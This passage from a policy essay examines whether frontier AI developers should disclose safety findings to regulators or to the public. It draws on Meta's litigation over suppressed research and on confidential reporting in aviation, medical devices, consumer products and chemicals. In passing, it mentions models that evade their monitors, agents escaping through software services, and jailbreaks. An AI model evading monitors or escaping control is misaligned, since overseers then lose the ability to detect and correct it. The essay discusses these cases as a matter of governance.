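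A company also has more reason to test if it can fix what it finds. Suppose it can repair a dangerous product for 10 and prove to buyers that the product is now safe. Even if it must publish everything, testing earns 100 − 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 96, which beats 90. Testing remains the better choice for any repair that costs less than 40. An AI developer can often strengthen a weak safeguard before release, so a duty to publish probably won't stop it from testing for one. The duty is more likely to discourage testing for problems that nobody knows how to fix, such as a model that has learned to evade its monitors.

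Lawsuits complicate this. Polinsky and Shavell find that if a company has to pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless, buyers don't need to know the risk and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. The company still wants to test, because it can use the results to estimate what the product will cost, including the harm. But no developer could pay for all the harm from a catastrophe. And in practice, plaintiffs use test results to prove that a company knew about a danger, which gives companies a reason not to test.

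### Meta's research on its users

Vanian (2026) writes in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that Facebook hired social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its service affected people. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health, especially girls'.

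After the *Journal*'s report, Mark Zuckerberg emailed two senior executives to suggest doing less of this research. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* quotes a remark that Apple "doesn't seem to study" such problems. Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research* reports that managers considered outsourcing sensitive research or disbanding some teams, but favored centralizing the research. The public learned of the email because New Mexico had sued the company, now called Meta, over child safety.

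The fullest insider account is Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, a former Meta researcher's written answers to the Senate. Sattizahn and five other current and former employees accused Meta of suppressing research on child safety, particularly in virtual reality. Sattizahn claims that after the Haugen leak, Meta's lawyers edited the results in nearly every report he published. They also allegedly:

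- Refused entire studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data.
- Made researchers redesign studies to collect less incriminating data.
- Ruled out analyses that might make Meta's products look harmful.
- Controlled which colleagues could see the findings.

Sattizahn writes that in one case Meta erased what researchers had learned in an interview about sexual harm to a child under 13. Meta replied that privacy law requires it to delete information collected from young children without a parent's consent. Sattizahn counters that the researchers interviewed the child's mother with her consent and collected nothing that identified the child. Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* reports that when another researcher felt uneasy about instructions to avoid finding evidence of harm, a manager advised them to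 "swallow that ick".

Meta called the employees' account a false narrative and denied that lawyers edit results. It said it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. In answers from the same Senate hearing, Savage (2025) quotes the company's position that there is "nothing controversial" about lawyers advising researchers on privilege. Sattizahn replies that the six whistleblowers carried out many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they complained about.

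### What the courts made of the lawyers' advice

Internal messages are better evidence than either side's later account because employees wrote them at the time and for one another. The District of Columbia obtained four sets of Meta's internal messages while suing the company, which then demanded them back as privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams described the messages in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated October 23, 2025. Researchers told each other that lawyers wanted them to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use those findings. They also discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk from lawsuits. Williams noted that Meta didn't dispute the messages' accuracy.

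Privilege doesn't cover communications in which a client seeks a lawyer's help with a crime or fraud, and Williams also applied this exception to other serious misconduct. She ordered Meta to hand over the documents, but she found only probable cause that Meta had used its lawyers' advice for misconduct and expressly left open whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In July 2026 the District's highest court declined to overturn the order, finding no "clear and indisputable error", reports the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had asked the court to reverse it.

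Federal judges in California were more protective of Meta's lawyers. In January 2026, one found that the crime-fraud exception didn't apply to certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In May, a magistrate judge let Meta withhold messages in which its lawyers had urged changes to a set of slides, but required it to produce the original slides so the states could see what had changed (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*).

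In August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers went further, saying that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and "not protected", according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She still protected one document that consisted entirely of legal opinion, and doubted whether Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook. If other judges follow her, AI developers won't be able to keep safety research secret simply by having lawyers supervise it.

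### How the trials ended

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had failed to protect minors from sexual predators and had misled the public about safety, and ordered it to pay $375 million (Harvard Gazette, 2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (ABA Journal, *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*, 2026). In August, the New Mexico judge ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance and added $567 million, bringing the total there to $942 million (Gil, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

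Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, ending a trial in Oakland before Zuckerberg could testify. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the settlement cost about a month's sales. In October, Meta also received a $25 billion penalty over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, which had little to do with research on teenagers. Legal experts expect an appeals court to reduce that penalty, according to *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026).

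Meta's own research was an important part of the evidence. Eberly reports in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* that jurors saw emails, survey results and presentations about harm to users. Lawyers questioned Zuckerberg about many of these findings in testimony shown to the New Mexico jury, and he played down their importance, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*.

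According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, Meta found in 2023 that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months. About 22% of the recommendations led to a request to follow the account.

### Did exposure reduce the research?

There is much better evidence that exposure changed what Meta's researchers could ask and write than that it reduced the amount of research. Zuckerberg wanted less research soon after the bad publicity, and the messages in the District's case show lawyers trying to limit particular studies because of legal risk. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified at both March trials, thinks research teams have lost the freedom they once had, according to TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*. But Meta kept doing research, and the groomer finding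 dates from two years after the leak. Nobody appears to have published a count of its safety studies before and after 2021.

Meta also wasn't reacting to a duty to publish. Its findings came out through a leak and lawsuits, so it had no control over the timing and looked as if it had something to hide. A company that routinely published its results might have faced less anger over each one. The case is better evidence that fear of lawsuits distorts research than that a disclosure law would distort it.

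Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company consistently put profits ahead of safety. If he is right, users gained little from the more candid internal studies until outsiders saw them.

AI developers may have even more to fear from their own records. A 1996 law, Section 230, protected Meta for years from suits over what its users posted. Olson reports that legal experts don't think it covers AI models, which create their own content. Eberly describes researchers' concern that AI companies study technical questions about their models more than the models' effects on people, especially children. Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI involve those effects, so companies have the strongest legal reason to avoid studying them. That this will discourage companies from looking is still a prediction. The leading developers continue to publish unflattering test results,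 even though state attorneys general quote them in court.

### Safe harbors

Safe harbors shield a company from some legal consequences if it reports or behaves as specified. For instance, a regulator might promise not to fine a company for a violation it reported promptly, while leaving the other costs of reporting in place. In the worked example, a safe harbor lowers *r*, and getting *r* below 30 is enough to make testing the only stable outcome.

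Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, make the more ambitious suggestion that capping AI developers' liability could persuade them to adopt rigorous safety practices and have a federal body certify those practices. The cap would be similar to the one in the Price-Anderson Act, which since 1957 has limited what the US nuclear industry must pay after an accident, based on the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a cap doesn't make an accident less harmful. Unless the government covered the losses above the cap, victims would bear them.

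One objection to a safe harbor is that it can protect negligence. A developer could report that its suicide safeguard fails in long conversations, do nothing about it, and claim protection when someone dies. It might even report every conceivable problem to be covered for all of them. A safe harbor could also weaken the threat of lawsuits, which is one of the main reasons companies take care.

Supporters can reply that the law should protect the act of reporting but not the conduct reported. The regulator then couldn't fine the developer for what it admitted, but the family could still sue over the failed safeguard and use chat logs, engineers' messages and testimony to prove its case. If the developer reported the fault and then did nothing, it could even be in a worse position, because it could hardly deny knowing about the fault. Lawmakers could also withhold protection from reports that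 are late, false or not followed by a reasonable attempt at a fix. This reply answers the objection to a narrow safe harbor quite well, but not the objection to a cap on damages. A cap would protect careless companies along with careful ones unless the certification were very good.

### Limits on using reports as evidence

Another option is to stop plaintiffs from showing a safety report to a jury. American courts already have a similar rule for repairs. If a company fixes a dangerous staircase after someone falls, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove that the company was negligent, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. A rule like this for incident reports would let a developer write candidly to a regulator without the report being used against it at trial. Plaintiffs could still prove the same facts in other ways.

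Courts have been reluctant to go further and protect internal safety reviews in general. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit refused to recognize a privilege for routine safety reviews, arguing that companies already have good reasons to carry them out, including the wish to avoid lawsuits. The Meta messages suggest that this argument was somewhat optimistic, since the wish to avoid lawsuits also led lawyers to discourage research.

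It is hard to decide which documents to protect. Protecting only the final report wouldn't have changed much at Meta, where lawyers were worried about slides, drafts and data. Protecting all of those would have made researchers safer but could have kept the groomer finding from the public and the juries. Companies would also be tempted to label any awkward document a safety review. A rule that covers only reports sent to a regulator is much harder to abuse, though it removes only part of the fear.

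### Anonymous reports and required tests

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that governments can gather information without punishing the companies that looked hardest for problems. Pilots have long been able to report near misses in a similar way. But there are so few frontier developers that a reader could often guess which one had filed a report, and an official who couldn't guess wouldn't know whom to ask for details. Anonymous reports are therefore more useful for studying common faults than for stopping a dangerous model.

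Requiring a minimum set of tests deals with the problem most directly. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies must report only the risk assessments they carry out, and no law sets minimum contents for those assessments, they have a reason to skip them or do them badly. California's internal-use summaries have this weakness, because large developers mostly decide what to assess. Arnold and Llerena also favor reporting on a regular schedule, partly because a deadline tied to a model's release encourages companies to rush.

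Required tests also have limits. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one, and don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress catches fire, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A required test for AI could also be out of date within months. No list of required tests would have included the hacking exercise that might have warned Anthropic about Mythos 5, because nobody had thought of it.

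Companies can also follow every procedure and still avoid learning anything unwelcome. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance.

Lawmakers can discourage companies from staying ignorant by holding them responsible for what they should have known, as product liability law often does. Senator Blackburn's office wrote that Meta's lawyers reportedly turned down studies partly to avoid "actual knowledge" of children on its platform. Under US privacy law, the operator of a general-audience website takes on special duties once it actually knows it is collecting a child's data, so it has a legal reason not to find out. If liability depended instead on what a reasonable company would have found out, evidence that a company had refused to look would help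 the plaintiff.

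## What happened in other industries that report in confidence?

People may report more problems if they don't have to admit them in public. American regulators have relied on this idea for decades, with good results in aviation and bad ones elsewhere. The five systems compared here differ in who must report, what the regulator may pass on and what the public sees.

| System | What it collects | What the public saw | What happened |
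|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Mistakes and near misses that pilots and others report voluntarily | Reports with the names removed | More than 2 million reports |
| Alternative summary reports on medical devices | Known malfunctions and injuries | Very little until 2019 | Surgeons searching the public database found few stapler failures |
| Consumer product hazard reports | Defects, injuries and deaths | What the manufacturer agreed to, with some exceptions | A dangerous baby sleeper stayed on sale |
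| Chemical risk reports | Evidence of substantial risk | Nothing from DuPont, which hadn't reported it | A private lawsuit exposed the risk |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Each plant's yearly releases of listed chemicals | The figures for each plant | Reported releases fell by nearly half, but the real fall was probably smaller |

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines.

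The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for instance, can describe the mistake to NASA. Analysts there may phone the pilot for more details. They then remove anything that identifies the pilot and send back the part of the form with the pilot's name, as proof of the report. The FAA can't use the report against the pilot unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if:

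- The pilot filed the report within 10 days.
- The violation was inadvertent, and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

Anyone can search the database of anonymous reports. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter about them and sends alerts about urgent hazards to the organizations that can fix them.

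NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives several thousand. The protection it gives people who report probably explains much of the increase, but airlines also now forward many reports that staff file internally. Flying became much safer over the same period, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so nobody can say how much ASRS contributed. NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file.

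Publishing a warning doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had already described close calls with helicopters there in ASRS reports. After the crash, investigators found more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come uncomfortably close near the airport, including 85 very close calls.

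### The hidden database of device failures

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to report malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths. Doctors and hospital engineers look up these reports in a public database called MAUDE. By the late 1990s the agency was receiving thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical, and had about 15 people to review them. According to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, officials worked out a system with the industry that let a company request an exemption for well-known problems with a particular device. The company could then send the FDA a spreadsheet every few months instead of filing individual public reports. Companies still had to report deaths in MAUDE.

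The FDA's program was meant to reduce paperwork, not to encourage companies to admit more. In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren, the director of the agency's device center, counts 108 exemptions since 1997 and argues that they freed reviewers to look for new dangers. That is a reasonable goal, but the FDA could have pursued it while publishing the spreadsheets.

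Because the FDA didn't publish these reports, its public database, MAUDE, became misleading. The surgeon Douglas Kwazneski saw a surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, lock up during an operation. He searched MAUDE for similar failures and found nothing. More than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he then surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. Robert Califf, who led the FDA for part of that period, told KFF Health News he had never heard of the program. A former manager at a device company said sales representatives could exploit the gap by showing doctors only the public reports.

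From 2017 the FDA required companies to publish the number of events in each summary, though not the details. KFF Health News published its investigation in March 2019, and that June the agency ended the program and released the old data. KFF Health News' *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research* puts the release at 5.7 million records, while the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports* puts it at more than 6 million. A data consulting firm calculated that the hidden records made up about 40% of all device reports over two decades. It also found that 44% of the devices in the hidden data were implants, compared with 10% in MAUDE, so the faults the FDA had hidden were not all trivial.

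Including the hidden reports, surgical staplers alone accounted for nearly 110,000 reports from 2011 to 2018, more than double the public figure, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. A nonprofit that advises hospitals on device safety ranked stapler misuse as its top technology hazard of the year and told surgeons to have a backup plan. Patients also used the data in lawsuits against manufacturers, which deny the claims.

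The FDA had put surgical staplers in its lowest-risk category, along with tongue depressors and bandages. In October 2021 it moved staplers for internal use to a stricter class, so companies now need the agency's review before selling a new one. It had proposed this in April 2019, two months before it released the full data, so the release can't have prompted the decision. But the FDA's order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021), explains that the scientific evidence behind such a change must be publicly available. Keeping reports secret can therefore make them less useful to the regulator as well.

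Nobody appears to have measured whether the release reduced injuries. The data also often didn't show what had happened to the patient. A record might list a "biocompatibility" problem with a breast implant but not whether the patient had developed cancer or needed a replacement.

Public reports can also be late or incomplete. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022. About 600,000 arrived after the 30-day deadline, including 1,004 reports of deaths, and another 685,000 had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. A regulator might embarrass those three into improving by publishing a table of late filers.

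### The baby sleeper that the agency couldn't easily name

Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) if they have information suggesting that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of injury or death. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act then limits what the agency can tell the public. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), the CPSC can disclose what a company reports only if it:

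- Has sued the company.
- Has accepted the company's plan to correct the problem.
- Has the company's permission.
- Publishes a finding that public health and safety require disclosure.

Before naming a manufacturer in any other public statement, the agency must normally take steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair, and give the company 15 days to comment. The company can also sue to block the release.

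These rules protect companies from false alarms, which can ruin a safe product. They also delayed a warning about the Rock 'n Play, a sleeper that held babies at a 30-degree angle. Fisher-Price began selling it in 2009 and eventually sold 4.7 million, although pediatricians recommended that babies sleep flat. The company learned of a death in 2012, and in 2013 a pediatrician wrote to warn it that the product was unsafe for routine sleep.

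In February 2018 the CPSC asked Fisher-Price for a full report. The company listed 14 deaths but denied that the Rock 'n Play had caused any of them. CPSC staff, who had counted 17, were alarmed. That May the agency warned parents that babies had died in inclined sleepers and urged them to use the restraints, but it didn't name the product or its manufacturer. Parents who owned a Rock 'n Play would have had to work out that the warning applied to it.

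The CPSC also commissioned research on whether babies could safely sleep at an angle. The study cost $248,000, less than 1% of Fisher-Price's 2017 sales of the sleeper. The company had never done equivalent research.

The public learned the product's name because of a clerical error. In early 2019 the CPSC sent injury data to the magazine *Consumer Reports* and forgot to remove product and manufacturer names. It asked the magazine to destroy the data, but the magazine refused and linked at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play. On April 1 *Consumer Reports* asked the agency for comment. That same day, the CPSC told Fisher-Price that it would issue a public warning and gave the company 24 hours to respond instead of 15 days. The agency announced a recall on April 12, about 14 months after first raising its concerns.

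The committee's staff, who prepared the report for its Democratic chairwoman, suggest that the sleeper might still have been on sale in 2021 if not for the error. That may overstate the error's role, because the CPSC's head of compliance also cited new reports of deaths and early results from the research. Section 6(b) doesn't explain the whole delay either, since the agency moved quickly under the existing law in April 2019, when it thought babies were in immediate danger. But the section made naming the product slow and legally risky while officials were still unsure. The car safety regulator has no such restriction, and one of its former heads says its freedom to speak helped it recall millions of deadly Takata airbags.

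Nobody can say how many babies an earlier warning would have saved. Even the recall didn't get every sleeper out of people's homes. CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock 'n Play as Tragedies Mount* (2023), a statement about the recall's weaknesses, reports more than 90 deaths, including eight babies who died after the recall.

### What DuPont didn't report

Confidentiality rules made little difference in DuPont's case, because for years the company kept important findings from the regulator too. It used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they obtain information that a chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. This duty applies even if the chemical hasn't hurt anyone yet, so it is broader than California's duty to report critical safety incidents.

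By 1984 DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, accumulated in human blood and had entered nearby communities' water. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents to reconstruct a meeting that year at which executives considered whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but control the emissions, or carry on as before. The executives chose to carry on, and the company doubled production.

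The EPA learned much of this from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farming family whose cattle had died near a DuPont landfill. He obtained the company's files through discovery. In March 2000, a DuPont lawyer wrote that the main risk of fighting the family in court was that the contamination would become public and lead to a class action. A quick settlement might have kept the files secret, but Bilott sent the EPA a 951-page submission dated March 6, 2001, which the agency includes in its list of exhibits (EPA, 2016). DuPont asked a court to stop him from sharing the documents with the government, and the court refused.

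According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical's Danger*, memos indicated that DuPont had known for more than 20 years that PFOA could cause birth defects. The EPA brought its case in 2004. DuPont argued that it didn't have to report the information because PFOA didn't meet the legal standard of substantial risk. A year later, DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, then the agency's largest civil administrative penalty, and to spend $6.25 million on research and school science programs. The settlement covered eight violations involving information that DuPont had obtained between 1981 and 2004, and seven of them were for failing to report substantial risks (EPA, 2005). Four of the violations involved information that the EPA obtained only after it had started the case. DuPont admitted no liability (Los Angeles Times, *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*).

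The penalty was small for DuPont. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* quotes an estimate that DuPont's whole settlement came to less than 2% of its profit from PFOA that year. An EPA official said at the time that it sent "a strong message" to other companies. DuPont later paid $3.3 million to settle another case over unreported chemical risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

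Lawsuits by people near the plant eventually cost DuPont much more, but too late to influence the decision in 1984. Shapira and Zingales calculate that a $1 billion payment in 2017 was equivalent to only $100 million in 1984, because a company can invest the money in the meantime. Even if executives had foreseen a sanction of that size, polluting without controls could still have been the most profitable choice if they put the chance of being caught and punished below 19%. Several unlikely events had to coincide before DuPont was held to account, so the executives could reasonably have thought the chance was even lower.

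Shapira and Zingales partly blame the law's reliance on self-reporting, which gave DuPont a reason to suppress what it knew about a very profitable chemical. Heavier penalties could make suppression more attractive, because the company would have more to lose if the truth came out. They prefer measures that get information out of the company, such as rewarding insiders who expose violations.

Officials protected people much more strictly once they had better information. In 2002 DuPont agreed to supply clean water to anyone near the plant whose water contained more than 150 parts per billion of PFOA. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* records that the limit fell to 0.5 parts per billion in 2006 and 0.07 in 2017, less than a two-thousandth of the original. Advances in science explain part of that change, but some of the research could have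 begun in the 1980s if DuPont had reported what it knew.

### Pollution figures that anyone can read

The Toxics Release Inventory works in almost the opposite way, because the EPA publishes what each plant reports. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress required American plants to report how much of each listed chemical they released. The inventory doesn't limit releases, so it relies on public pressure to get companies to cut pollution.

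The pressure began before the first national figures were published in 1989. Monsanto promised in 1988 to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell most then cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

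Some of that fall did not reflect lower releases. Plants usually estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and they can change the method. They also stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a certain amount, even if they still release some. Lori Bennear estimated that this reporting threshold could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported drops didn't always match the readings. For lead and nitric acid, the reported figures also had an unusual mix of first digits, which can indicate invented or heavily rounded numbers.

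Ordinary pollution laws also became stricter in the same years, so their effect is hard to separate from that of publication. Companies may respond very differently from one another. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, who studied thousands of plants in the inventory, expected those near their company's headquarters to respond more, partly because managers could monitor them more closely.

Drinking water provides a clearer test of what publication adds. Water suppliers already had to report violations to regulators when Congress also required them to send customers an annual report. Only the larger suppliers had to mail it directly. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that the mailing requirement cut violations by 30% to 44%. The regulator already knew about the violations, so the improvement apparently came from telling customers.

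A public inventory can omit hazards that companies aren't required to report. DuPont's plant released PFOA throughout the first two decades of the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory, but companies didn't have to report it until 2020. People living next to the plant could not have learned about the PFOA in their water from the EPA's published figures.

### When did secrecy help?

ASRS keeps the pilot's name secret, which is the part of the report that other pilots need least. They can learn that an approach to an airport is confusing without knowing who reported it. In the stapler and baby sleeper cases, secrecy kept the public from learning which product was failing, which was what they most needed to know. A confidential system is therefore much easier to defend if it can remove the name and still publish the lesson.

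The protection also does more to encourage reports in aviation. Often only the pilot knows about a mistake, and he or she might not report it without protection. Device makers and Fisher-Price already had a legal duty to report, with penalties for failing to. Secrecy may have made them somewhat more candid, though there is little evidence that it did, and it clearly made the danger harder for others to see. DuPont had a duty to report and still didn't, because it had little reason to expect anyone to find out.

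Aviation and the pollution inventory also had a planned way of getting information to the public. In the other three cases, the public depended on luck. A journalist spent months uncovering the device reports, the sleeper was identified because of a clerical error, and the EPA saw DuPont's files only after a lawyer investigated the deaths of a herd of cattle. A confidential system can run for decades without publishing its lessons if nobody is responsible for doing so.

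### What carries over to AI

Commentators disagree about how far AI should copy other high-risk industries. According to Kierans and colleagues, some would transfer existing safety controls with only small changes, while others would choose different tools for different kinds of harm. Kierans and colleagues favor the second approach. They also cite research showing that methods for finding hazards in aircraft and medical devices can find problems in AI systems too, but work well only if someone keeps monitoring the system after release.

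Several features of the five systems seem useful for AI:

- *A recipient that can't punish the person reporting.* An engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet might tell a body like NASA sooner than an attorney general. ASRS takes reports from individuals, while the AI incident laws mostly rely on companies.
- *Lessons without names.* A warning that agents are escaping through a common type of software service is useful to every developer, whoever discovered it.
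- *A regulator that may name a dangerous product.* Cal OES can't make the CPSC's mistake of sending out a vague warning if it sends no warning at all, but California's secrecy rules leave users in much the same position as the parents.
- *A duty that starts with evidence of risk.* The chemical law would cover something like the pathogen result in the earlier example, which no American AI law clearly requires a developer to report as an incident.
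- *Regular figures that outsiders can check.* The air monitors showed which pollution reports to doubt. AI regulators would need their own tests to do the same.

Other features depend on having many people who could have written a given report. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report about a wrong altitude could have come from almost any of them. With so few frontier developers, keeping a report anonymous might mean removing so much detail that the lesson would be lost. That is less of a problem for ordinary mistakes, such as badly configured tests, than for rare and frightening capabilities.

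AI models also change much faster than staplers. The FDA had eight years of reports on similar devices when it reconsidered their risk, and Fisher-Price sold much the same sleeper for a decade. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. If a regulator took 14 months to issue a warning about a model, most users would have moved on to another one. A warning about how developers train or test their models would stay useful longer, because companies tend to reuse their methods.

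Aviation regulators can divide the number of accidents by the number of flights. AI has no established equivalent of either number. There is no agreement on what counts as losing control of a model, how serious an incident must be to count, or whether to compare incidents with users, tasks or hours of work. A rise in reports could mean that models had become more dangerous, that people were using them more, or that developers had become better at noticing problems. Medtronic, which makes surgical staplers, reported about 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving its staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after it lost its reporting exemption, though the staples hadn't become 11 times more dangerous. If a rise in AI reports came without a similar explanation, a company that had started monitoring its agents properly could look reckless beside one that hadn't.

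AI findings are also much more likely than reports of jammed surgical staplers to help someone cause harm if published. That can justify withholding the details of a jailbreak, but it is a much weaker reason to hide which model was affected or that the safeguard failed.

Fisher-Price had to persuade millions of parents to stop using a product already in their homes. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers has an easier job in this respect, because it can change the model or switch it off for everyone within hours. An early warning could therefore prevent nearly all the later harm. The company loses this advantage once it publishes the model's weights, because people can keep running their own copies despite a regulator's warnings.

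## Which duties should frontier developers have?

Telling a regulator more than the public makes sense if the regulator can use the extra information in ways nobody else can, or if other people could use it to do harm. Some safety findings meet both conditions, and others meet neither. A good way to judge the arguments on each side is to ask what the recipient would do with the finding.

### Why tell regulators more?

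Information hazards are the most familiar reason to tell regulators more than the public. Suppose a test transcript shows a model helping someone make a pathogen. Government biologists could compare the transcript with classified intelligence and decide whether the danger is new. Most of the public could do nothing useful with it, and a few people might use it to make the pathogen.

But the hazard usually comes from a finding's details. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) examines how much AI helps novices with biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The researchers published overall results and left out anything that could serve as instructions. They argued that concealing the evidence would obscure a fast-changing risk and make it harder to govern. If they are right, information hazards justify withholding the instructions but not the overall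 results.

Publishing a flaw that nobody has fixed is dangerous. The developer's engineers can do the most about it, along with engineers at other companies whose models have the same flaw. A regulator can't patch a model, but it can quietly warn the other companies. Once all the affected companies have fixed the flaw, they have much less reason for secrecy, so this argument supports delaying publication, but not withholding the finding permanently.

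Some findings come mixed with trade secrets. Kolt and colleagues would separate the two, so that an incident report describes the dangerous use but leaves out the model's architecture, training methods and data. Sorting the information is difficult in practice. In their appendix on biology, tests of whether a model can help someone make a controlled pathogen go to governments, other participating developers and independent experts, while tests of general laboratory skills go only to governments. One test could easily measure both, and Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap.

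Publication could also speed up competition. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power toward internal use, competitors might feel compelled to accelerate their own AI research. The company could tell a regulator the same fact without prompting that reaction. This argument for confidential disclosure deserves more attention than the usual one about trade secrets, because it concerns everyone's safety and not just one company's profits. However, it holds only if competitors wouldn't find out about the shift anyway.

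The public may also misread what a company publishes. A count of incidents, such as California's for OpenAI, means little without an explanation of what counted as an incident. A regulator can ask the company for that explanation, but the company can also include it in the publication. Officials misread things too, and if a report is confidential, no outsider can point out their mistake.

A regulator's power to act, where it has any, is the best reason to tell it more. An agency that can demand further tests, order a fix or delay a release can protect everyone at once, which no reader of a system card can do. A confidential report to an agency without such powers only makes one more office aware of the danger. Under SB 53, Cal OES mostly collects reports and summarizes them for other officials.

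### Why tell the public nearly as much?

Agencies can be weak, like the understaffed FDA office that reviewed device reports. They can also be captured, which means they come to serve the industry they regulate. AI expertise is scarce enough to make capture a real concern. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, notes that one contributor is now at Cal OES, another is now at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project is at OpenAI. That doesn't suggest anyone behaved badly, and Cal OES needs people who know the subject. But an official who might want a job at a developer next year has a reason to go easy on it.

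Elections can also end developers' duties to report to regulators, but findings already published stay public. For example, the federal government lost its legal claim to developers' test results when President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI.

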